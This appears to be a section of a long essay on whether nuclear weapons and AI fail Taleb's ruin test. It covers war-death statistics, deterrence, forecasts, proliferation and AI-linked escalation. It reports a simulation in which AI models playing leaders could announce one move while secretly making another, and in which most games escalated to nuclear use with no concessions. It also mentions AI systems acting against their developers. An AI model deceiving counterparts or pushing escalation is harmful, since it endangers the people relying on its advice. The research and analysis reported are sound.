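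Neither side has direct evidence, because no two countries have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other. The record shows that leaders can keep a war from becoming nuclear, but it is much weaker evidence that they could keep a nuclear war small. The problems with warning and command suggest that keeping it small would be harder.

### What two thousand years of war deaths show

If wars can escalate, a few should be far larger than the rest. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) looked for this pattern in 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. To compare wars from different periods, they scaled each death toll up to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion.

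The estimated distribution of war deaths has a very fat tail. It implies that, among the largest wars, a war ten times as deadly is still about a fifth as likely. The deadlier wars therefore add about twice as much to the average death toll as the less deadly ones. If this pattern continued without limit, the average would be infinite, but a war can't kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite.

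This cap causes a technical problem. The standard tools for fat tails assume that events can be arbitrarily large, and the data contain nothing near the cap to show how the pattern changes there. The largest conflict by share of world population was China's Three Kingdoms period, which killed about 19%. Cirillo and Taleb solve the problem by converting each death toll into a "dual" number that has no upper limit:

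dual number = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*))

Here *Y* is the death toll, *H* is the world population, *L* is the smallest toll included in the calculation and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula hardly changes the size of any war in the record. A toll of 73 million, the middle estimate for World War II, becomes about 73.4 million. But a toll of 3.6 billion, half the world's population, becomes about 5 billion, and a toll of 99% of the population becomes about 33 billion. As the toll approaches the world population, the dual number goes to infinity. The two researchers fit an ordinary fat-tailed curve to these dual numbers and then convert the result back into deaths.

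For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on the 2015 scale, the average toll in the historical record is 17.7 million. The estimated true average, called the "shadow mean", is 36.9 million, about twice as high. With other minimum death tolls, it is between 1.85 and 2.88 times the historical average. The shadow mean is higher because it accounts for possible wars larger than any in the record, which are rare but large enough to raise the average.

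They acknowledge that the data are poor. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million deaths, and historians sometimes combine many separate campaigns into one war. To check whether these problems affected the result, they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts and repeated this 100,000 times. In more than 99% of trials, the tail remained fat enough to imply an infinite average.

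They also found no trend since 1500 in how often large wars begin. The gaps between these wars look like the gaps between random events that occur at a constant rate. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people, not adjusted for population, came about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely. Several decades without a large war are therefore normal, and they neither show nor rule out that the world has become more peaceful.

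In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion from better but narrower data, the battle deaths in 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. Large wars began about once every 6 years before 1940 and once every 13 years afterwards. This drop could be chance, because when Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful as the postwar one. The postwar pattern would have to last about another century to be good statistical evidence of a change. Clauset adds that a moderate change may have happened already, but not a dramatic one.

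*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) does find a change in the timing of wars. It reports that the gaps between conflicts follow a power law, a type of fat-tailed distribution, and that its exponent has risen since the nineteenth century. A higher exponent means fewer very long gaps, so this finding does not support the idea that the world is becoming more peaceful.

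Most of these wars took place before 1945, which limits what they can show about nuclear war. World War II killed its victims over six years, and people could have stopped it at many points, whereas a nuclear war could kill more people in a day. Nuclear weapons may also have made great-power wars rarer, in which case the old rate no longer applies. Cirillo and Taleb suggest that the danger has grown, because a war in ancient Italy could not reach Australia but a war in the Middle East could now draw in the whole world. This is plausible, but they base it on their knowledge of the modern world, not on their statistics.

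The data also can't show whether a war could cause human extinction. The dual formula allows death tolls arbitrarily close to the whole population, but estimates in that range depend on the chosen curve, since no war in the record has killed even a fifth of humanity. The study does support the more modest claim that the deadliest war so far is a poor guide to how deadly a war could be.

### Deterrence as a barrier

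Taleb and colleagues' 2014 paper described oceans and mountains as barriers that keep harm local. The closest equivalent for nuclear war is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. Fear of retaliation may stop a government from using the first weapon, and if one is used, fear of something worse may stop both sides from escalating.

In 2017, when North Korea was threatening to fire missiles toward Guam, Taleb told Bloomberg Television that he thought terrorism and pandemics were greater risks to the United States. "Nuclear is something we're good at, the military's good at," he said, according to NYU Tandon's *'Black Swan' Writer Taleb Downplays North Korean Nuclear Threat*. He complained that the military was bad at fighting militias.

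Taleb's remark has some support. Armed forces have put great effort into locks, procedures and training to prevent unauthorized launches, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the remark fits badly with his own argument, made with Cirillo two years earlier, that a long gap between great wars proves little. He was also talking about which threats to worry about first, so the remark is not a considered judgment that nuclear weapons pass the ruin test.

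The absence of nuclear use since 1945 rules out some very high estimates of the risk. If the chance of nuclear use had been a steady 5% a year, the world would have had less than a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without it. But the record is compatible with a risk of 1% a year or one close to zero.

Unlike an ocean, which still separates two continents after one has burned, deterrence depends on large forces that are ready to fire, and those forces can spread the war if deterrence fails. Deterrence may therefore prevent many small wars while making the rare failure much worse, which produces a fat tail. It could have kept the peace for eighty years and still leave the world exposed to a systemic disaster.

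### How likely experts think it is

The largest survey of specialists on this question is by the Open Nuclear Network (2024), which works to reduce nuclear risk. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the two parts of the survey. The experts' median answer was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to the announcement, *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

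If the risk stays the same from year to year, the experts' estimate is about 0.25% a year, or 23% over a century, and the superforecasters' is about 0.05% a year, or 5% over a century. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts know more about the subject, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to study it, which could raise the experts' estimates.

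These forecasts are about deaths, and 10 million people could die in a war that never spread beyond one region. To get from nuclear use to ruin, one has to multiply several probabilities. The following numbers are an illustration only, chosen to show how the steps combine:

| Step | Assumed chance | Chance per year of getting this far | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 1% a year | 1% | 63% |
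| The conflict escalates to general war | 30% | 0.3% | 26% |
| The war causes a severe nuclear winter | 50% | 0.15% | 14% |
| The result is ruin (low assumption) | 1% | 0.0015% | 0.15% |
| The result is ruin (high assumption) | 50% | 0.075% | 7% |

Nearly all of the difference between 0.15% and 7% comes from the chance that survivors never recover, the step with the least evidence. The 0.15% result is close to Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the century. The earlier steps also affect both results. If the chance of general war is only 0.05% a year, as the superforecasters' answer implies, the results fall to a sixth, or about 0.025% and 1.2%.

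The 30% for escalation is little better than a guess. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study in which skilled forecasters and specialists answered questions about both nuclear use and what would follow it. One aim was to see how uncertain such forecasts are from how much the participants disagreed. The chance of escalation also depends on how the first weapon is used, because a single weapon fired at a ship may be easier to contain than one fired at a capital.

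### How AI could bring a nuclear war closer

AI could change the first two numbers in the table, the chance of nuclear use and the chance of escalation. The most widely reported evidence is from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which their developers have since replaced.

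On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and privately chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, were based on an "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn drew up in the 1960s. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed of the accident.

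At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18% of the attacks alone. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

All-out war was much rarer and happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a less extreme step. The post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes how the simulation handled accidents. The criticism is fair, because accidents could only make things worse in the simulation, whereas in a real crisis a failed missile or a lost order might also make things better. Even so, the result illustrates how a limited strike can lead to all-out war without anyone choosing it.

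The setting mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of the games with no deadline and in all of the games with a deadline. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. A game between two copies of Claude, which generally treated each other's threats as credible, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. This result fits poorly with deterrence theory, which usually treats credible threats as stabilizing. But the models were playing to win a game and had no cities to lose, so the results are weak evidence about human leaders. They are better evidence about the advice such models might give leaders under time pressure.

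P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, thinks no leader will hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that dictators are even less likely to do so than elected politicians (*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, AI Frontiers, 2026). There is also no nuclear war to train an AI on, and an enemy might be able to fool it. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launches. Singer adds that most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance, so armed forces have little need for AI to find them.

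This argument is persuasive about the launch order itself, but less so about the steps before it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to both their conventional forces and their nuclear command systems. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that peacetime data may not prepare such tools for a crisis. A leader might even want to give up some control, because an automatic threat is harder to dismiss as a bluff. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

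Singer expects AI to make humans more likely to start a nuclear war, for three reasons. Governments that fear falling permanently behind in AI feel less secure. AI can mislead them, through deliberate fakes or its own mistakes. AI also helps guide new gliding missiles that dodge radar, which could cut the time they have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Short decision times are partly an old problem, since submarines close to shore have long left very little time.

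A recent incident shows how an AI mistake could start a crisis. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials called off the operation after they found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). One source said the report "almost started a war". The account relies on four anonymous sources, and boarding a ship is far less serious than using nuclear weapons. But boarding this one could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers, and the error was in the information, not in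 a decision by a machine.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on technology and security, argue that better information would not remove the danger. They describe psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments in which nearly 3,000 Americans considered a nuclear strike that would end an imaginary war with Iran and save American troops. About 32% supported the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 28% if it would kill 2 million.

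When the researchers showed both options side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5%, but support for using either weapon rose to 40% because the smaller strike now seemed moderate. Since the participants made these choices with accurate figures, Slovic and Lin worry about an AI that floods leaders with correct reports during a crisis, and about a Pentagon review meant to give the president more nuclear options. The participants were not leaders and knew their choices were hypothetical, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of what leaders would do. The effect of showing options side by side is harder to dismiss, because advisers do present presidents with lists of options.

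AI could also lower the risk, for example by catching false alarms like Petrov's. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts by assuming that rapid AI progress is as likely to cut the yearly risk to a tenth as to multiply it by ten. On average, this would still raise the risk. If the yearly risk is 0.25% now, it would become either 0.025% or 2.5%, which average about five times the present risk.

The risks from nuclear war and AI are therefore linked. If AI doubled the yearly chance of nuclear use in the illustration from 1% to 2% and changed nothing else, the risk of ruin over a century would rise to about 0.3% on the low assumption and 14% on the high one. That increase would come entirely from nuclear war and would not require any AI system to escape human control.

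## Whether the spread of weapons makes the danger systemic

Proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, gives more governments the means to start a nuclear war. Taleb and colleagues condemned modified crops partly for the way they spread. Nuclear weapons spread differently, so that argument does not show that they also fail the ruin test.

### Two meanings of spread

Taleb and colleagues write that modified crops have a "propensity to spread uncontrollably", because their genes can pass to wild plants without any human decision. A virus also spreads on its own, and each infected person can infect several more, so a small release can become a large one. Soot from burning cities also drifts around the world on its own, but it does not multiply.

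A nuclear weapon stays where its owners put it. Another country gets one only if its government decides to build it and works on it for years, and the government can change its mind at any stage. Countries can also give up weapons they already have, whereas nobody could recall a gene that had spread to wild plants. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory a few years later.

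Harm can spread widely even when it depends on human decisions. Taleb and colleagues count financial crises as systemic, and those spread through the decisions of bankers and investors. Nuclear weapons have also spread somewhat in this way. The Soviet Union built a bomb because the United States had one, India tested a device ten years after China did, and Pakistan followed India. But this chain took more than fifty years, whereas a bank run can take days. Other governments had time to intervene, and they often succeeded. A new bomb also does no damage until a country uses it.

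### What makes the bomb slow to spread

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them, the most recent being North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, so the low number does not show that he was wrong to worry. Fear of such a future was one reason governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

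The hardest part of making a bomb is obtaining fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, while weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share with thousands of centrifuges. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, but a reprocessing plant has to separate it from intensely radioactive waste. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as a rough measure of the material needed for one bomb.

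In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that secret proliferation was unlikely after the Cold War because fissile material was hard to get and the large plants that make it were easy to spot. A small laboratory is enough to assemble the weapon itself, so inspectors concentrate on the material.

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognized nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

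Inspections have sometimes failed badly. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons program, much of it at undeclared sites. The IAEA then gained broader powers, but only in countries that agree to them.

Alliances also reduce the demand for nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons programs during the Cold War and stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. This effect could weaken if allies stop trusting American promises to defend them. In recent polls, around seven in ten South Koreans have favored building their own nuclear weapons.

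AI could weaken the technical barriers. Allison and Herzog worry that language models will supply practical know-how that once required experienced weapons designers, and that 3D printing will make centrifuge parts easier to produce discreetly. They describe the balance with a simple index:

relative advantage = ability to hide a program − ability to detect it

They set hiding at 20 and detection at 50, so the index, hiding minus detection, starts at −30, which favors the detectors. In their scenarios, AI improves hiding quickly and smoothly, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a scandal like Iraq's. If the index rises above zero, a secret program becomes more likely to succeed than to be caught. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the model can't predict when the index might cross zero. AI can also help inspectors search satellite images and trade records. Because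 a chatbot can't supply uranium, know-how would matter most to a government that already has the material.

### The treaties in 2026

Nine states still have nuclear weapons, the same number as before, but arms control agreements have weakened. According to Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, the end of New START in February 2026 left the American and Russian arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal in which both sides would avoid drastic steps for six months while they discussed a successor.

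No successor has followed. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow 41 years earlier (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

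The lack of limits also strains the NPT, because the nuclear powers' promise to disarm was part of the original bargain. In May 2026, the third review conference in a row ended without agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards.

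Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty remains in force and still binds its parties despite the failed conference.

The loss of inspections in Iran is more serious. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in 2026. Before the first strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. The IAEA can no longer establish how much remains, what form it is in or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, although Iran would normally enrich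 the uranium further before using it in a bomb.

In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack. Inspectors have had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025 and in recent months have visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

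Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian politicians are also debating whether to leave the NPT. The head of the parliament's national security committee has promised to pass an exit law quickly if the country's leaders decide on one, according to the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). The treaty requires only three months' notice of withdrawal.

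Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. Some may conclude that a bomb would have kept Iran safe, because the United States has not attacked North Korea since that country acquired one. Others may conclude that a country that moves toward a bomb risks being attacked before it finishes.

### Waltz and Sagan on whether more bombs bring more caution

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. Leaders start conventional wars because they think they can win without losing too much. Against a nuclear opponent, they risk losing their largest cities even if they are winning on the battlefield. Waltz thought a few bombs that could survive an attack would be enough to make any government careful, including a poor or dictatorial one. In 2012 he extended the argument to Iran, saying he expected an Iranian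 bomb to balance Israel's.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that the armed forces and bureaucracies that handle the weapons do not always do what a careful leader would want. Officers may press for an attack before a rival's arsenal is ready. Military routines may leave weapons easy to find and destroy. Complicated systems also have accidents, and the people responsible may hide them instead of learning from them. Sagan expected new nuclear states to have these problems too, often with weaker civilian control and a hostile neighbor only minutes away by missile. Waltz and Sagan published their arguments together in a 1995 book.

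Conflict between India and Pakistan has since provided evidence for both sides. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir. The fighting stayed limited and Pakistan withdrew, as Waltz would have expected. But Pakistan's generals may have dared to send troops because they thought their bomb would protect them, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite Kargil as a case of attempted nuclear blackmail.

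In 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate. During the two countries' 2025 war, India attacked infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

Both men could be right if nuclear weapons prevent many wars but occasionally fail to prevent one. The ruin test gives more weight to Sagan's worry, because the caution Waltz expects would have to hold in every serious crisis for as long as the weapons exist. But Waltz's argument still counts in an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. If the weapons prevent conventional wars that would kill millions, those lives matter even though the wars would not have caused ruin.

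### How many rivalries a new holder adds

The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of holders:

possible pairs among *n* holders = *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, and fifteen would form 105. Increasing the number of states by two thirds would therefore almost triple the number of pairs.

Counting every pair of nuclear-armed states exaggerates the danger, because most pairs have no reason to fight. Britain and France are allies, and Israel has no territorial dispute with China. A pair matters only if the two governments have a quarrel they might go to war over and can reach each other with their weapons. On a rough count, seven pairs meet both conditions today: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; India with Pakistan and China; and Russia with Britain and France.

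If Iran built a bomb, the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states would rise from 36 to 45, but the number of dangerous pairs would rise only from seven to nine. The two new ones would be Iran's rivalries with Israel and the United States. If each dangerous pair had a 0.1% chance of nuclear war each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such war in a century would rise from about 50% to about 59%.

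Those numbers are only an illustration. The chances are not really independent, since the United States, Britain and France would probably fight Russia together. An Iranian bomb might also lead other countries to build their own. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow as soon as possible if Iran built one.

The risk of an accident or theft grows with the number of countries that have nuclear weapons, even if those countries have no enemies. A single stolen bomb could destroy a city, but the harm would be local unless a government mistook the explosion for an attack by a rival.

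### From power plants to weapons

Taleb and colleagues judged nuclear power mainly by its radiation, accidents and waste. If nuclear power also helps countries build bombs, the case for their conditional approval is weaker, because a power program could contribute to harm far beyond the area around its reactors.

The strongest technical link is through fuel plants, because centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. Ignoring losses, a plant needs about 140 kilograms of natural uranium to obtain one kilogram of uranium-235. At 4.5% enrichment, the level of the fuel at Bushehr, about 22 kilograms of uranium remain. At 60%, less than 2 kilograms remain. By the industry's standard measure of enrichment work, enriching natural uranium to 4.5% takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching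 it to 60% takes about 99%.

Civil nuclear programs have helped countries build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, took centrifuge designs from the Dutch part of a European company that made fuel for power stations. Khan's network then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A civil program can also provide legal cover for a government that builds the technical means to make a bomb but postpones the decision to make one, which Allison and Herzog call hedging.

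But power reactors are neither necessary nor sufficient for a bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China all tested bombs before they had commercial power reactors, and Israel and North Korea have bombs but no such reactors. About thirty countries run commercial power reactors, and most have never built a weapon.

Statistical studies disagree about whether civil nuclear programs make countries more likely to pursue weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and concluded in 2009 that countries receiving civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire bombs, especially when they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons. He argues that this is because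 a civil program makes a secret weapons effort easier for others to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

So few countries have built bombs that one or two cases can change such results. A government that already wants a bomb may start a nuclear power program to disguise that goal, which would make the power program look like the cause. The history supports a link between sensitive fuel technology and the ability to make weapons, but it is weak evidence that nuclear power makes a country want them.

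A reactor's danger is mostly local if the country that owns it does not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The United Arab Emirates gave up both when it arranged to build its Barakah power plant, so the main danger there is an accident or an attack. In May 2026, a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at Barakah and forced the plant to use backup generators, according to the IAEA (2026). Even a severe release of radiation there would mostly harm the region. But when a country owns an enrichment plant, whether the danger stays local also depends on inspections and on what its future governments decide.

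### What proliferation adds to the risk

The number of countries with nuclear weapons is a poor measure of how much damage a nuclear war could do. In 1986, when North Korea had no bomb and Pakistan had not tested one, the world had almost six times as many warheads as it does now. Russia and the United States still own about 86% of today's warheads. China's arsenal may grow from roughly 600 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. That increase would be larger than the present arsenals of India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea combined.

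A new holder of ten Hiroshima-size bombs could kill millions of people but could hardly cause nuclear winter alone. If 100 such bombs on cities produced 5 Tg of soot, ten would produce about 0.5 Tg and cool the world by little more than a tenth of a degree. A small arsenal could still lead to a larger war by drawing in a great power, and small arsenals can grow. India and Pakistan together now have more than three times as many warheads as the standard regional war scenario assumes.

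Proliferation makes a first nuclear use more likely, but the harm becomes systemic only if the war that follows burns enough cities. If nuclear wars always stayed small and their soot never reached the stratosphere, the spread of weapons would mean more regional catastrophes, but none would threaten humanity as a whole. Even if proliferation stopped completely, the American and Russian arsenals would remain, and they are large enough to cause a nuclear winter on their own.

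## Whether the verdict on weapons carries over to AI

Nuclear weapons can do systemic harm, and they meet the ruin test if their defenders must show that recovery is nearly certain. A verdict on one technology applies to another only if both have the features that led to it, so calling AI "the new bomb" does not by itself justify the same verdict for AI.

The *Hindenburg*, for example, burned in 1937 because the hydrogen that kept it aloft caught fire. A helium airship may have the same shape and size and carry as many passengers, but helium doesn't burn. A critic who condemned helium airships because of the *Hindenburg* could list many similarities and still be wrong about fire. A helium airship might still be dangerous for another reason, such as storms.

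Nuclear weapons endanger the whole world because one detonation can provoke many more, soot from the resulting fires can ruin harvests everywhere at once, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild.

AI could cause a nuclear winter only by helping to cause a nuclear war, since AI itself does not fill the stratosphere with soot. P. W. Singer fears such a war, and his article for AI Frontiers links fears of this kind to the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to catastrophe. In 2026 the clock moved to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Even if an AI error started the war, the warheads would do the damage, so a world with fewer warheads would be safer from such errors.

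A failure of AI might still cause permanent loss worldwide, but that is the conclusion the comparison was supposed to support, so it can't also be the evidence. Someone has to show how the failure would spread and why nobody could undo it.

The journalist Derek Thompson observes that people use the nuclear analogy to argue for export controls, to argue for government attention, and to argue that the stakes are existential. Each argument depends on a different similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. Export controls work only if AI requires something that governments can withhold, while the case for government attention may require only that AI be militarily important. Even if both of these arguments are right, they are not evidence that AI threatens civilization.

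### Reactor, bomb and AI side by side

The last column of this table partly covers systems more capable than today's, so several of its entries are possibilities nobody has observed.

| | Nuclear reactor | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm crosses borders | Wind and water carry radioactive material, which thins out with distance | Retaliation spreads the war, and soot spreads through the stratosphere | Through shared software and networks, or through AI systems that act in many places |
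| What triggers it | An accident, a natural disaster or an attack | A decision to launch, perhaps after a false alarm | A mistake, deliberate misuse, or a system that acts against its developers' wishes |
| Cost of copying | Billions of dollars and several years for each plant | Years of work and scarce material for each new holder | Very low for a trained model, but high for the chips to run many copies |
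| Whether exposure can be kept small | Yes, with small reactors placed far apart | Only if a war stops after a few detonations | Perhaps while one company holds the model, but hardly after it has spread |
| Chance of recovery | Good outside the contaminated area | The sky clears in about a decade, but nobody knows how well survivors would rebuild | Good after most outages and attacks, but perhaps none after a lasting loss of control |
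| Quality of the evidence | Decades of accident records | Two bombed cities, many tests and climate models, but no general nuclear war | Real incidents with existing systems, but only experiments and arguments about stronger ones |
| Peaceful benefits | Electricity | Possibly fewer large wars, and almost no civilian use | Uses in nearly every kind of work, including medicine and science |

In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, Taleb suggested a quick way to tell local harm from systemic harm. If one person drowns in a swimming pool, the neighbor is no more likely to drown, but if one person dies of COVID, the neighbor's risk goes up. By this standard, a reactor accident is more like the drowning and a nuclear attack more like the infection.

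AI fits both descriptions, depending on how people use it. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice may harm only that patient. If thousands of hospitals use the same model, a flaw in it could harm patients in all of them at once, even though the harm doesn't spread from one hospital to another.

Taleb also proposed insurance as a test, telling Ferriss that a risk companies can insure has thin tails and an uninsurable one has fat tails. Reactors do not pass this test as cleanly as he suggests, because many countries cap what operators must pay after an accident, and some governments promise to cover part of the cost. AI does worse on the test, since several large American insurers asked regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude it from ordinary business policies. Insurers can absorb one large loss, but they would find it much harder to pay thousands of simultaneous claims from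 one faulty model. Their caution suggests fat tails, but it is not evidence of ruin, since insurers often exclude floods and wars too.

Even for nuclear weapons, people dispute whether exposure can be kept small. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) asked specialists whether a war below the threshold for nuclear winter is realistic, given the risk of escalation. It also raised the worry that studying such wars might make leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons, since they might come to see a small nuclear war as safe.

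Nuclear history is useful for thinking about AI because it shows that a technology can be a systemic danger even if each use of it is local. The bombs of 1945 destroyed two cities but did not cause a nuclear winter. By 1963 governments had also set off more than 400 nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, which spread fallout around the world but did not darken the sky. Someone who judged the weapons by those explosions alone would have missed the danger of a war against hundreds of cities.

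AI's record so far is therefore weak evidence that it will only ever do local harm. Local harms don't always add up to a systemic one, though. Falls from ladders, for example, kill many people, but one fall doesn't cause others, however many ladders are in use.

### The objection that AI is not a weapon

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. They wrote for AI Frontiers in 2025 that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". The most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb, while most uses of AI will probably be commercial. Even armed forces use AI for jobs such as maintenance and intelligence work.

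They also argue that governments can't withhold advanced chips as effectively as bomb material. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken many of the best chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed.

The last difference Horowitz and Kahn describe is in military value. Even a single old nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like engines or electricity, whose value depends on how good they are and how well people use them. They acknowledge that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

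These are good arguments against copying the nuclear non-proliferation system, which is what Horowitz and Kahn wanted to show. They give less reason to think that AI would pass the ruin test. A technology with many peaceful uses can still do systemic harm, and those uses may make people less willing to give it up. If governments can't control who has AI, they will also find it harder to keep the danger local. Only the gradual growth in AI's value is reassuring, because people might learn from small failures before they face large ones.

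The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar objection in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He wrote it after the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some commentators had reasoned that no government would let a private company set the terms for using nuclear weapons, so no government should let one set the terms for using AI.

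Patel replies that a bomb "does one thing", while AI is more like industrialization. By the commentators' reasoning, nineteenth-century governments could have seized any factory they liked. The Industrial Revolution also led to chemical weapons, aerial bombing and eventually the atomic bomb, but free societies responded by restricting those weapons rather than taking over all industry. Patel adds that the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. He would change his mind if one company gained a large enough lead to take over the world.

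This is mainly an argument about who should control AI. Industrialization is an awkward example to use when arguing about systemic harm, because it warmed the whole planet, which no single factory or car could have done. A general-purpose technology can become a systemic danger simply because so many people use it. Taleb thinks people should stop polluting because they can't be sure how much damage the pollution will do.

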